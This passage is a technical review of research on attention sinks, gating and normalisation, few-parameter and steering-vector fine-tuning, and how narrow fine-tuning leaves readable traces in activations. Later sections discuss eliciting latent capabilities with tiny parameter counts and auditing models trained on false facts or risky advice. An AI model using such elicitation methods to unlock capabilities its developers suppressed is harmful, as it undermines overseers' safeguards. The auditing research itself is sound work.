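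Three small GPT-2 models performed equally well after training: a standard one, one with an extra learned token at the start of every text, and one with explicit biases, which add a learned constant key and value to each attention head. Massive activations formed in the first two but not in the third. The extra token probably didn't prevent them because it enters only at the bottom of the network, so the model still has to turn it into a constant key and value for every later layer. The explicit biases supply that key and value directly in each head.

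### Gates and normalisation in models with 2 billion parameters

In January 2026, Qiu, Huang and colleagues from Alibaba's Qwen team reported a much larger set of runs. They trained models with 2 billion parameters on 120 billion tokens and kept the total parameter count constant by narrowing the feed-forward blocks. They tested gated attention and three changes to the normalisation layers.

GatedNorm multiplies the output of each RMSNorm layer by a small learned gate:

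$$y = \text{RMSNorm}(x), \qquad y' = y \odot \text{sigmoid}\big(W_{\text{up}}\,\text{swish}(W_{\text{down}}\,y)\big)$$

where swish is a smooth nonlinear function, $\text{swish}(z) = z \cdot \text{sigmoid}(z)$. PreAffine multiplies the vector by a learned scale before normalisation, giving $\text{RMSNorm}(\lambda \odot x)$. Dynamic Tanh replaces normalisation with a function that treats each coordinate separately:

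$$\text{DyT}(x) = \gamma \tanh(\alpha x) + \beta$$

Replacing RMSNorm with Dynamic Tanh stops a large coordinate from rescaling the others. With RMSNorm, raising the last number in (1, 1, 1, 1) to 100 shrinks the other three outputs to 0.02. With Dynamic Tanh and $\alpha = 0.5$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, they stay at 0.46 whatever the last number is.

| Model | Largest activation | Final loss |
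|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6,000 | 1.964 |
| Gated attention | 2,800 | 1.957 |
| Gated attention and PreAffine | 640 | 1.954 |
| Gated attention and GatedNorm | 430 | 1.951 |
| Dynamic Tanh | 73 | 2.216 |
| Dynamic Tanh, with gates after it and in attention | 53 | 1.969 |
| Standard, activations capped at 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.970 |
| Standard, activations capped at 100 | – | diverged |
| Gated attention, activations capped at 10 | 10 | 1.960 |

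The capped runs are the most informative. A cap of 100 makes training diverge in the standard model, but with gated attention even a cap of 10 raises the loss by only 0.003. This is what one would expect if large activations serve to rescale other signals and a gate can do the same work. Dynamic Tanh fits too. By itself it does badly, and gates recover most of the loss. (The paper puts the cost of Dynamic Tanh at 0.259, which is the distance from the gated model. From the standard model it is 0.252.)

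PreAffine moved the large values from the activations into the parameters. In one model, the learned scale applied to a single coordinate before normalisation grew to 7.19, while the ordinary scale applied after normalisation shrank to 0.06. The coordinate still raised the root mean square and was then scaled down to almost nothing, just as a large activation would have been, so the model kept its old solution.

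Gates even changed which feed-forward block worked best. The usual block computes

$$W_{\text{down}}\big((W_{\text{up}}x) \odot \text{swish}(W_{\text{gate}}x)\big)$$

Swish can grow without limit, so the block can produce very large activations. Replacing it with a sigmoid, which never exceeds 1, cut the largest activation from 6,000 to 1,300 and raised the loss from 1.964 to 1.975. With gated attention and GatedNorm, the sigmoid version had a slightly lower loss than the swish version, 1.948 against 1.951. Part of swish's usual advantage may therefore be that it makes large activations easy to produce.

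The capped runs may show only that gates make training more robust to disturbances of any kind, since gates also helped models survive a learning rate that was too high. Another random seed might reverse differences in loss of 0.003, though the drop in the largest activation from 6,000 to 430 is far too big for that. In a mixture-of-experts model with 24 billion parameters, adding GatedNorm to gated attention raised the average score on 11 benchmarks from 52.7 to 54.8, so the benefit does not seem to be confined to the smaller models.

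The extra parameters do not explain why gated attention helped. When Qiu, Wang and colleagues added four experts to each layer of a mixture-of-experts model, the change added 400 million parameters and lowered perplexity from 6.03 to 5.96. Using a single gate for each attention head instead added 1.6 million parameters and lowered perplexity to 5.79.

The result for Dynamic Tanh is less secure. Sun, Canziani and colleagues put it into a model with 7 billion parameters and found that it performed no worse, with a perplexity of 10.0 against 10.1 for the standard model. The learning rate may explain much of this disagreement. Their runs used 0.0003. In the Qwen experiments, the standard model trained at 0.0043, but the Dynamic Tanh model diverged at that rate and trained successfully at only one of the rates tested, 0.0005. So Dynamic Tanh may be no worse as an architecture but less suitable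 for fast training at a high learning rate.

In the same 7-billion-parameter model, Dynamic Tanh also reduced massive activations without reducing sinks. The largest activation was 153, compared with 3,818 in the standard model, but the share of heads with a sink rose from 46 to 61 per cent.

### What a replacement has to respond to

Adding a gate doesn't always remove attention sinks. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models that differed in what controlled the gate on the attention output.

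| What controls the gate | Heads with a sink | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| A fixed learned number for each head | 41.3% | 1,884 |
| The token's position | 41.1% | 1,755 |
| The token's identity | 31.1% | 1,966 |
| The current vector, one gate for all heads | 31.2% | 316 |
| The current vector, one gate for each head | 6.4% | 186 |

Perplexity stayed between 10.0 and 10.2 throughout, so these models reached almost the same loss through different internal mechanisms. A gate evidently has to act on each head separately and respond to the current vector to replace a sink.

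Massive activations are easier to remove than attention sinks. One gate shared by all heads nearly eliminated the activations but left many of the sinks. The earlier Qwen experiments showed the same pattern. Head-specific gates reduced the attention on the first token from 46.7 to 4.8 per cent, according to Qiu, Wang and colleagues, and *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) reports that the average largest activation fell from about 1,053 to 94. Gates with scores shared across heads also shrank the activations, but 30.1 per cent of the attention still went to the first token.

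One fixed number does work if it sits inside the softmax. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models give each head a learned *sink logit* $b$, which enters the denominator of the attention weights:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{b} + \sum_k e^{s_{ik}}}$$

With $b = 8$, it has the same effect as the sink in the earlier example: irrelevant tokens keep only 3.2 per cent of the weight, but a highly relevant token can still receive a large share. Although $b$ is fixed, its effect depends on how well the tokens match the query. A fixed multiplier of 0.032 on the head's output would shrink the relevant token's contribution as well.

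Wang (2026), in *Abstention and Noise Filtering*, uses the sink logit to work out what gates on the value vectors contribute. Suppose a gate $g_j$ depends only on the value vector $v_j$ that it multiplies, and a query gives token $j$ the attention weight $a_j$. The gates let through a share $Z$ of the attention and give each token a new weight $w_j$:

$$Z = \sum_j a_j g_j, \qquad w_j = a_j g_j / Z$$

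The new weights again add up to one. The head averages the value vectors with these weights and multiplies the result by $Z$, so the gates change the mixture of tokens and shrink the output. If a head attends equally to two tokens with gates of 1 and 0.2, $Z$ is 0.6. The output is then scaled to 60 per cent, and the first token's share of it rises from 50 to 83 per cent. Wang uses "noise filtering" for the ability to suppress unwanted content and "abstention" for the ability to attend to nothing.

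Gates of this kind lowered the loss but left the sinks in place. They treat a value vector the same way for every query, so the gating cannot depend on whether a given query needs any information. A lower loss after adding a gate is therefore poor evidence that the gate has taken over a sink's function.

### When the large weights adapt and the gate goes unused

In the experiments so far, training made use of the component that researchers offered it. Aquino-Michaels (2026), in *Routing Absorption in Sparse Attention*, reports a case in which it largely did not. The gates were meant to learn which earlier tokens matter to each query, so that a model could skip the others. For each pair of tokens, a gate computes a score

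$$G = (xW_{gq})(xW_{gk})^T/\sqrt{d_{\text{gate}}}$$

and the sigmoid of that score scales the attention between them. The main experiments used a transformer with 31 million parameters, of which the gates made up 1.3 per cent.

Aquino-Michaels compared learned gates with frozen random gates, first while the rest of the model trained and then with the rest of the model frozen. A second set of runs added gates to Qwen3-1.7B, a pretrained model with 28 layers, and let the attention weights of a few layers train. The table gives perplexities.

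| Model | Other weights that trained | Learned gates | Random gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 million parameters | All | 48.73 | 49.83 |
| 31 million parameters | None | 37.29 | 46.86 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | None | 10.71 | 42.26 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 2 attention layers | 10.13 | 23.07 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 4 attention layers | 10.03 | 21.04 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 8 attention layers | 10.48 | 17.40 |

When the small model was frozen, the gates did almost all their learning within 500 steps. When the gates and model were trained together for 50,000 steps, learned gates were only 2.2 per cent better than random ones. Removing the jointly trained gates, or replacing their scores with noise, had little effect. This amounts to a restoration test on the gates, and it shows that most of the learning happened outside them.

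Aquino-Michaels uses the term *routing absorption* for the way the rest of the model adapts to whatever the gates do, so that improving the gates helps little. The Qwen3-1.7B results support this well. As more layers became free to train, the perplexity with random gates fell from 42.26 to 17.40 while the perplexity with learned gates stayed near 10, shrinking the gap from 31.6 to 6.9. In a separate run with gates in one layer, where only that layer's attention weights were free to train, learned and random gates both ended at a perplexity of 8.80.

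The result for the small model is harder to interpret. Weights trained alongside random gates scored 49.83, while weights trained without gates scored 46.86 when Aquino-Michaels attached random gates afterwards (lower is better). If the jointly trained weights had adapted well to the gates, they should have scored better. Joint training may simply have gone badly with both kinds of gate, since the same model scored 37.32 with no gates.

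Even so, these experiments refute the idea that training always lowers the loss through the smallest component. Aquino-Michaels suggests that the large weights dominate because they outnumber the gate parameters by about 80 to 1. The earlier calculation with 100 expert weights under Adam shows how that could happen, since many small changes can add up to more than one change in a router. But Aquino-Michaels varied the size of the gates only with the model frozen, so the suggestion remains untested.

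The outcome probably also depends on what a gate lets the model do. A gate on a head's output lets the model easily silence the head, which otherwise requires an attention sink. A gate that selects relevant tokens adds little, because softmax attention already does this. Even on the frozen model, the learned gates only matched the perplexity of the model without gates.

A component also needs a gradient to learn. When the gates kept the 64 highest-scoring tokens and blocked the rest completely, no gradient reached the scores. Learned gates ended at 71.22 and random gates at 71.24. An MoE router avoids this problem because its scores also weight the outputs of the experts it selects.

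Another experiment measures how much worse a model can perform after a change to a component that its weights had adapted to. Aquino-Michaels took an ordinary model and the model trained with soft gates, froze both, and trained new gates on each to predict which 64 tokens should get the most attention. The predictions were about equally accurate. But when attention was limited to the predicted tokens, the ordinary model had a perplexity of 48.6 and the soft-gate model had one of 601.6. The same kind of mismatch between weights and components can distort a restoration test.

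Similarly, in mixture-of-experts (MoE) models, assigning tokens to experts with a fixed hash function has matched a learned router. Unlike these new gates, however, the router in a trained MoE chooses among experts that already differ, so even a small change in routing can immediately change the output. A later section covers unlearning methods that freeze the router.

### Two methods for adding numbers

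Sums modulo 59 offer a rare chance to see whether architecture changes the method that a network learns, because researchers can describe the method exactly. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small transformers on the task and varied how much freedom the attention had:

$$M' = \alpha M + (1-\alpha)J$$

Here $M$ is the ordinary matrix of attention weights and $J$ is a matrix of ones. At $\alpha = 1$ attention works as usual, and at $\alpha = 0$ every token gets the same weight.

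Many of these networks place the numbers on a circle, like the hours on a clock face. Zhong and colleagues describe two ways to continue. The *clock* method adds the angles $x$ and $y$ of the two numbers, using formulas such as

$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x \cos y - \sin x \sin y$$

This requires multiplication, which attention can provide because it multiplies weights and values that both depend on the input. The *pizza* method averages the two points instead. Their midpoint is

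$$\cos\!\left(\tfrac{x-y}{2}\right)\Big(\cos\tfrac{x+y}{2},\; \sin\tfrac{x+y}{2}\Big)$$

On a 12-hour clock, 1 and 3 lie at 30 and 90 degrees. Their midpoint is at 60 degrees, and doubling that gives 120 degrees, or 4 o'clock. A network can approximately double the angle using absolute values, which ordinary feed-forward neurons compute easily.

The pizza method works poorly for numbers that lie opposite each other, such as 1 and 7 on a clock face, because their midpoint is the centre of the circle and gives no direction. With 59 numbers, no pair is exactly opposite, but some come close. Networks get around this by using several circles, with the numbers in a different order on each. In one network without learned attention, a single circle gave 32.8 per cent accuracy and three gave 91.4 per cent.

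Zhong and colleagues told the methods apart by measuring how much the correct answer's score depends on the distance between the two inputs. On their scale, where 0 means the score depends entirely on this distance, a typical pizza network scored 0.17 and a typical clock network 0.85. Networks with little learned attention (low $\alpha$) mostly used the pizza method, and those with more mostly used the clock method. In wider networks, the switch from pizza to clock came at a higher $\alpha$. Zhong and colleagues attribute this to the feed-forward layers, which gain capacity as the network widens, while each attention weight remains a single number.

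The comparison leaves out most of the networks, so it does not clearly show that architecture determines the algorithm. Only 34 per cent of the successful one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles, and among deeper ones the share was about 6 to 12 per cent.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) disputes that there are two methods. It found that both kinds of network contain groups of neurons that respond to numbers spaced at roughly equal intervals. For example, one group in a pizza network responds to numbers about four apart. Several groups with different spacings together identify the answer, much as the Chinese remainder theorem recovers a number from its remainders.

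Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, then compared hundreds of trained networks, along with models that Zhong and colleagues had released. They found that the input to a typical first-layer neuron has the form

$$\cos(2\pi f a/n + \phi_L) + \cos(2\pi f b/n + \phi_R)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the numbers to add, $n$ is 59, $f$ is a frequency and the $\phi$ are phases. If the two phases are always equal, the inputs to a group of such neurons form a flat disc. If the phases vary independently, the inputs form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Networks with uniform attention and with learned attention both produced the disc, including the released network that was supposed to use the clock method.

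Networks did learn the torus when Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues changed the architecture to place the vectors of the two numbers side by side instead of adding them. Once a network has added the vectors, each neuron must apply the same weights to both, so the phases have to match, whereas placing them side by side lets each neuron weight them separately.

The later evidence about the geometry of the first layer is strong because it covers so many networks. But Zhong and colleagues measured something slightly different, how the outputs depend on the inputs, and networks that share a geometry could still use it in different proportions. If Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues are right, learned attention made multiplication available and the networks hardly used it, much as the jointly trained models hardly used their gates. Adding the vectors, by contrast, made multiplication unavailable, and training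 could not restore it.

### Scale and timing

Most of these networks are tiny by current standards, and at least one result changes with size. Wang trained matched models with 10 million to 350 million parameters, using three seeds for each variant. At 10 million, a sink logit lowered the loss by 0.0185, and adding a gate on the value vectors lowered it by only another 0.0036. At 350 million, the sink logit lowered the loss by 0.0103 and the gate by another 0.0089. Results from the smallest models alone would therefore suggest that gates help almost entirely by letting heads attend to nothing. But the sink logit estimate at 350 million has a standard error of 0.0084, so the exact split between the two effects at that size is uncertain.

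Large public models are consistent with the experiments on sinks. Qiu, Huang and colleagues examined Qwen3-235B-A22B, which has no attention gates, and found strong sinks and activations above 1,000. In Qwen3-Next, which has gated attention, the sinks are weaker and the largest activation is 38.5. GPT-OSS, which has learned sink logits, has neither sinks on real tokens nor massive activations. Both newer models still have coordinates that are large for nearly every token, as expected, because their changes to attention leave RMSNorm as it was. The models also differ in data, size and training, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the gates.

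It may also matter when a component becomes useful. In the 24-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, large activations surged during the first tenth of training with PreAffine and then shrank, while GatedNorm produced no early surge. Qiu, Huang and colleagues suggest that PreAffine's learned scales were at first too small to do the rescaling, so the model relied on large activations until the scales had grown.

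Safety training starts from a trained model, whereas most of these runs started from random weights. The few results on adding gates late are mixed. In Qwen3-1.7B, new gates learned quickly while the other weights stayed frozen. But when *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* added gated attention to Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B during fine-tuning, both models did worse than with the paper's own method for reducing sinks. The new gates may have disturbed what the models had already learned.

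## Experiments that train only biases, normalisation parameters or a few numbers

Aquino-Michaels froze the rest of a model to see what new gates could learn by themselves. Other researchers have trained only biases, normalisation parameters or a handful of numbers. If changing a few constants is enough to meet an objective, ordinary training could at least use the same architectural shortcut.

### Random networks with trained normalisation

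Frankle, Schwab and Morcos (2020), in *Training BatchNorm and Only BatchNorm*, gave image classifiers random weights, froze them, and trained only BatchNorm's scale and constant for each feature.

Training only the 8,300 BatchNorm parameters of a 110-layer network gave 69.5 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10 per cent. Training all 1.7 million parameters gave 93.3 per cent. With only BatchNorm trained, accuracy rose with depth, from 48 per cent at 14 layers to 82 per cent at 866. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, a 200-layer network trained the same way had the right class among its top five guesses for 32 per cent of images.

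As a control, Frankle and colleagues trained two randomly chosen weights per feature instead of BatchNorm's scale and constant. Accuracy was at least 17 percentage points lower on CIFAR-10 and never exceeded 4 per cent on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, 8 to 16 random weights per feature were needed to match the accuracy from training the two BatchNorm parameters. The scale controls a whole feature, which a single weight alters only slightly.

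Training switched some features off by moving their scales close to zero. In the 110-layer network, 27 per cent of the scales ended within 0.01 of zero, as did 33 per cent in a 101-layer ImageNet network. Setting these scales to exactly zero did not affect accuracy.

A bias can also switch a neuron off, since a neuron that computes $\max(0,\, w \cdot x + b)$ outputs zero for every input in the data if $b is sufficiently negative. *Expressivity of Neural Networks with Random Weights and Learned Biases* (2024) proves that, with high probability, wide networks with random weights can approximate a broad class of functions through their biases alone. *The Expressive Power of Tuning Only the Normalization Layers* (2023) proves that a large enough random network can exactly reproduce a smaller one through its normalisation parameters. These theorems show that suitable values exist, but not that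 gradient descent would find them.

### One trained vector per layer

In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) added a steering vector to the residual stream after each layer of a pretrained language model and trained only these vectors. Each vector is the same for every token. Llama 3.1 8B needs 32 vectors of 4,096 numbers each, or 131,072 numbers in total, less than 0.002 per cent of the model.

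The training method was reinforcement learning. The model writes several solutions $y$ to each problem $x$, and a solution earns a reward $r$ of 1 if it gives the correct answer in the required format and 0 otherwise. The parameters then move in the direction

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\big[(r - \bar r)\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\big]$$

where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability of the solution and $\bar r$ is the average reward for that problem. Solutions that do better than average become more likely.

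The table compares the vectors with full training and with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and adds to them the product of two thin, trained matrices. GSM8K contains school word problems and MATH contains competition problems. Each number is the percentage of correct answers after training on that benchmark's training set.

| Benchmark | Model | Before | All weights | Steering vectors | LoRA |
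|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.6 | 78.9 | 73.8 | 76.5 |
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 29.3 | 86.5 | 79.9 | 85.4 |
| GSM8K | Llama 3.1 8B | 1.1 | 76.5 | 70.4 | 74.2 |
| GSM8K | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 66.0 | 87.2 | 87.2 | 85.4 |
| MATH | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5 | 44.5 | 51.4 | 53.7 |
| MATH | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.7 | 70.4 | 65.3 | 69.4 |
| MATH | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.8 | 27.4 | 22.1 | 24.3 |
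| MATH | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 32.5 | 52.4 | 50.8 | 50.4 |

The vectors came within 7 points of full training in every case and beat it once, on Qwen2.5-1.5B. Full training probably went badly there, since Sinii and colleagues tried only a narrow range of training settings. The starting scores near 1 per cent also exaggerate the gains. An answer in the wrong format scores zero, so part of each gain presumably comes from learning the format.

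The steering vectors fell short mainly in the models without instruction tuning. Sinii and colleagues suggest this is because a steering vector adds the same vector at every token, while LoRA's addition depends on the token. LoRA narrowed most of these gaps but did not always close them.

### What the vectors change

A follow-up, *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025), trained a single vector in one layer at a time. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 14.3 per cent on six mathematics benchmarks before training, 42.9 per cent with a vector in every layer and 43.8 per cent after full training. A vector in the last layer alone raised the average to 29.4 per cent, achieving about half of the gain from full training.

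No later layer processes that last vector, so it mostly raises the logits of certain tokens. It mainly made "To" more likely as the first word of the answer. Adding "To" to the end of the prompt improved the untrained model by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. If the designers wanted better reasoning, this part of the gain came from a shortcut.

Greater confidence explains another part of the gain. These scores come from sampling, in which the model picks each token at random according to its probabilities. Always picking the most probable token is equivalent to scaling the logits up without limit. This change alone raised the untrained Qwen model from 14.3 to 24.8 per cent and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from 11.7 to 21.5. With trained vectors in every layer, Llama scored 25.8 per cent when sampling, so greater confidence could account for about 70 per cent of its gain.

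Vectors worked better in the middle layers of the Qwen model than in the last layer, reaching about 40 per cent. How they do so is still unclear.

### Thirteen numbers

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went much further with a method called TinyLoRA. It changes each weight matrix $W$ to

$$W' = W + U\Sigma\Big(\sum_i v_i P_i\Big)V^T$$

Here $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ describe the two strongest directions of $W$, the $P_i$ are fixed random 2 × 2 matrices, and only the numbers $v_i$ are trainable. Many matrices can share the same $v_i$, in which case changing one number shifts all of them at once in a fixed pattern.

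Reinforcement learning that trained only 13 numbers (26 bytes) raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on GSM8K from 76 to 91 per cent, and training 120 numbers raised it to 95 per cent. But in the paper's other experiments, which used a different set-up, the same model scored 88.2 per cent before this training, and training 13 numbers raised that to only 91.8. Much of the 15-point gain in the first set-up may therefore come from adapting to a particular prompt or answer format. In the second set-up, the gain was larger on the harder problems of MATH-500, a 500-problem test set, where the score rose from 64.6 to 74.6 per cent. Training all 7.6 billion parameters raised it to 78.2 per cent.

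Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with ten models in *How Low Can You Go*. On MATH-500, the base version of Qwen2.5-7B gained 6.9 points with 4 parameters, 16.9 with 256 and 28.5 with an ordinary LoRA of 81 million parameters. Base models from the Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek families gained at most 1.9 points with up to 4 parameters. The instruction-tuned Qwen model gained only 2.9 points even with LoRA, much less than Morris and colleagues found. Kulkarni and colleagues limited answers to 1,024 tokens, about a third of the limit in the earlier MATH runs. This lower limit could matter if training helps partly by making answers longer.

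They also replaced gradient descent with a search that tries values for the few parameters, scores each attempt on a batch of problems, and uses the scores to choose the next values. With 4 parameters, the search raised the base Qwen model's score by 10.3 points, compared with 6.9 for reinforcement learning. Results from training a few parameters by gradient descent can therefore understate what those parameters can do.

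*Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports a less favourable result. The experiments started from a model with 1.5 billion parameters that had already learned to reason from a larger model's solutions. Its average score across six benchmarks was 40.5 per cent before training, 41.8 after training only the normalisation parameters, 42.5 with LoRA and 44.9 after full training. Yin and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning needs a minimum number of trainable parameters. However, they used the same learning rate for every method in this comparison. In the first steering-vector study, the learning rates for the vectors were 5 to 1,000 times higher than for full training, so Yin and colleagues' normalisation parameters may have moved too little. They also found that training only multipliers on keys, values and feed-forward activity lowered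 the average to 22.3 per cent, which small steps cannot explain.

### Reinforcement learning and supervised training

When Morris and colleagues used supervised training on written solutions, their model scored only 83 per cent on GSM8K with 13 trained parameters and 84 per cent with 120. Supervised training worked best with at least a million trained parameters.

Their explanation is that supervised training gives the parameters more information to store than reinforcement learning does. Supervised training lowers the loss on every token of a solution, including choices of wording that do not affect whether the answer is right. If each token carries half a bit of information, a 200-token solution contains 100 bits. Thirteen 16-bit numbers can store 208 bits, or about two such solutions. In reinforcement learning, four attempts at a problem give at most four bits of reward, all of them about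 correctness. Differences in wording that do not affect the reward tend to cancel out over many attempts.

This is still a hypothesis, because the supervised runs trained on solutions from the dataset, while reinforcement learning trained on the model's own. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that supervised training on a model's own outputs might behave differently. Supervised training of the same 13 numbers on the model's own correct solutions would test this.

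### An existing skill or a new one

Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already has the knowledge it needs and that training changes only its style, for example by making answers longer. Sinii and colleagues also interpret their first results as evidence that the skill was already there. But they assume that a steering vector can only amplify features the model already has, and the theorem about learned biases shows that constants can make even a random network compute new functions. The vectors for Llama 3.1 8B also contain about twice as many numbers as the 64,700 BatchNorm parameters that turned a random 866-layer network into an image classifier. So the success of the vectors alone cannot show that the skill was already present.

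The case is much stronger when only 13 numbers are trained. They take up 26 bytes, enough for about 26 letters of text. That is far too little to describe how to solve word problems, so nearly all of the method must come from the frozen weights. The random network's BatchNorm parameters, by contrast, take up about 250,000 bytes at four bytes each.

*Bits That Count* estimates how much generalisable information a model absorbs during training. It finds that bringing out an existing capability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one, and its controlled experiments link this difference to whether the model already had relevant knowledge. A score before training is not enough to distinguish the two cases, because a hidden capability and an absent one can produce the same score (*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, 2026). The distinction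 matters for safety because people with few resources may be able to bring out a hidden capability.

Most of the other evidence also favours selection, at least for part of the gain:

- *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* finds that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can recover up to half of the gain from full fine-tuning. Recovering 95 per cent takes thousands to tens of thousands.
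- In *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs*, 29 worked solutions were enough to bring out substantial reasoning ability in a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters. Versions with 1.5 and 7 billion gained little or got worse, although their validation loss improved.
- Steering vectors trained on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B gave the instruction-tuned version 74 per cent of the gain from its own vectors. Transfer was less reliable between Qwen models, and in one case it lowered the score.

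Results from repeated sampling are more mixed. Yin and colleagues' untrained model was correct in only 32.4 per cent of its attempts at the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, but it solved 76.7 per cent of the problems at least once in 32 attempts. After full training, 34.9 per cent of attempts were correct, but the share of problems solved at least once fell to 56.7 per cent. On another set of 30 competition problems, that share rose from 23.3 to 40 per cent, so training may have added something there.

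Another possibility is that the base model memorised the benchmark, in which case the trained numbers could be bringing out memorised answers. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) finds signs that Qwen2.5's pretraining data included problems from MATH-500, AIME and another competition benchmark. That might explain why Qwen models improve from training so few parameters, though differences in architecture or other training data could also explain it. On newly generated arithmetic problems, the paper found that only correct rewards improved Qwen2.5 beyond its original ability, whereas other studies had reported gains on the public benchmarks even from random or incorrect rewards.

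Memorisation is unlikely to explain everything. Steering vectors in every layer raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the 2025 AIME, which took place after the model's release, from 3.3 per cent (when always picking the most probable token) to 17.8 per cent. This is weak evidence, because the gain is only four or five problems out of 30. A better test would train the same few numbers on newly generated problems in two models, only one of which had seen similar mathematics in pretraining. If only that model improved, the numbers would be selecting an existing skill.

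### What training does without the restriction

Even if changing a few parameters is enough, ordinary training may not rely on them. When Frankle and colleagues trained every parameter, only 4 to 5 per cent of the BatchNorm scales ended near zero, compared with 27 to 33 per cent when they trained only BatchNorm. Full training mostly changed the features themselves rather than switching them off. Aquino-Michaels's gates also contributed little when the whole model was trained together.

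Reinforcement learning of a whole model also seems to differ from TinyLoRA. Yin and colleagues found that full training spread its changes evenly across the strong and weak directions of the weight matrices, whereas TinyLoRA can use only the two strongest directions of each. The restricted experiments also freeze the other weights, which removes the competition between fast and slow parameters, so they cannot show how often training would learn a constant if all the weights could change. However, LoRA sometimes learns to add a nearly constant vector even though it could do more.

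## What fine-tuning changes inside dense language models

Researchers found LoRA's nearly constant vectors by comparing ordinary language models before and after fine-tuning. These models are *dense*, meaning every parameter is used to process every token, so they have no router that training could change to divert a request. Training can still add an offset that shifts the residual stream to favour some of the model's existing processing over the rest.

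### Comparing a model before and after training

The simplest comparison runs both models on the same text and subtracts their residual streams at the same layer and token:

$$\delta(x) = h_{\text{after}}(x) - h_{\text{before}}(x)$$

The average of $\delta$ over many texts is the constant part of the change, and whatever is left over depends on the input.

Subtracting the original weights from the fine-tuned ones doesn't fully show how the model's computation changed, because a change $\Delta W$ to a weight matrix adds $\Delta W x$ to its output, which depends on the input $x$. Suppose every input is either (10, 1) or (10, −1), and training adds 0.1 to both weights of a neuron. The neuron's output then rises by 1.1 or 0.9. The weight change acts almost like adding a bias of 1, because the first component of the input is always 10.

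To find out whether a difference affects behaviour, researchers use *activation patching*, which copies activations from one model into the other. Copying new activations into the original model tests whether a change is enough to produce the new behaviour. Copying old activations into the fine-tuned model is a restoration test, and it can be limited to a single direction $u$ of length 1:

$$\tilde h = h_{\text{after}} + u\,\big(u \cdot h_{\text{before}} - u \cdot h_{\text{after}}\big)$$

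In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) applied these methods to 33 models fine-tuned on something narrow, such as a set of false facts or a habit of giving risky financial advice. They averaged the activation differences over the first five tokens of 10,000 unrelated web texts. Adding a scaled-up version of this average to the residual stream made the models write text that resembled their fine-tuning data. An AI agent with access to these results worked out the broad aim of the training for 91 per cent of the models. An agent that could only chat with the models managed 39 per cent, even when allowed ten times as many questions.

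Restoring the old component along the average difference raised the loss on the fine-tuning data in all three models tested and lowered the loss on ordinary text in two of them. Minder and colleagues regard the offset as a form of overfitting because it helped the models fit their training data but made two of them worse on ordinary text. Mixing in one ordinary text for every ten training examples weakened the offset considerably, though one model then learned the false facts less well. Broad chat training left little or no trace of this kind. Most of the experiments below use narrow data, so they probably overstate how much ordinary post-training relies on constants.

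### LoRA updates that act as steering vectors

In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) studied cases where a model learns more than its training examples state. In one task, they trained Gemma 3 12B to pick the risky option in many made-up scenarios, without labelling any option as risky, and then tested whether the model would describe itself as a risk-taker. In another task, the model learned the distances from "City 12345" to known cities and then had to name the city.

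They used LoRA adapters of rank 64, which can add vectors in up to 64 independent directions and vary the direction with the input. Adapters in a single layer often worked as well as or better than adapters in every layer. They then recorded the vectors that a single-layer adapter added at 20 tokens of a training example and 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about the battle of Trafalgar. Almost all of the 780 pairs of vectors had a cosine similarity close to 1 in absolute value, so the adapter was using roughly one of its 64 directions.

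Cosine similarity ignores length, and its absolute value also ignores sign. An adapter could score near 1 and still act as a gate, adding a long vector at some tokens and a short or reversed one at others. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged the vectors into one of fixed length and added it to the original model. On a task of identifying a numerical function, this reproduced much of the generalisation, but less reliably than the adapter. Vectors trained directly did as well as LoRA or better on every task except one with a backdoor. In the city and function tasks, however, the researchers added the vector only at the code name, so they had already decided where it should act.

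Some of the vectors are easy to interpret. For a model trained to avoid risks, the vocabulary items closest to the vector included "cautious" and words for "reduce" in several languages. Others are more puzzling. In the function task, the trained vectors hardly resembled the obvious candidate, which is the equivalent of the difference between the model's activations for a real city's name and for its code name, "City 12345". Training with different random seeds also often gave quite different vectors, so many different constants can apparently have the same effect.

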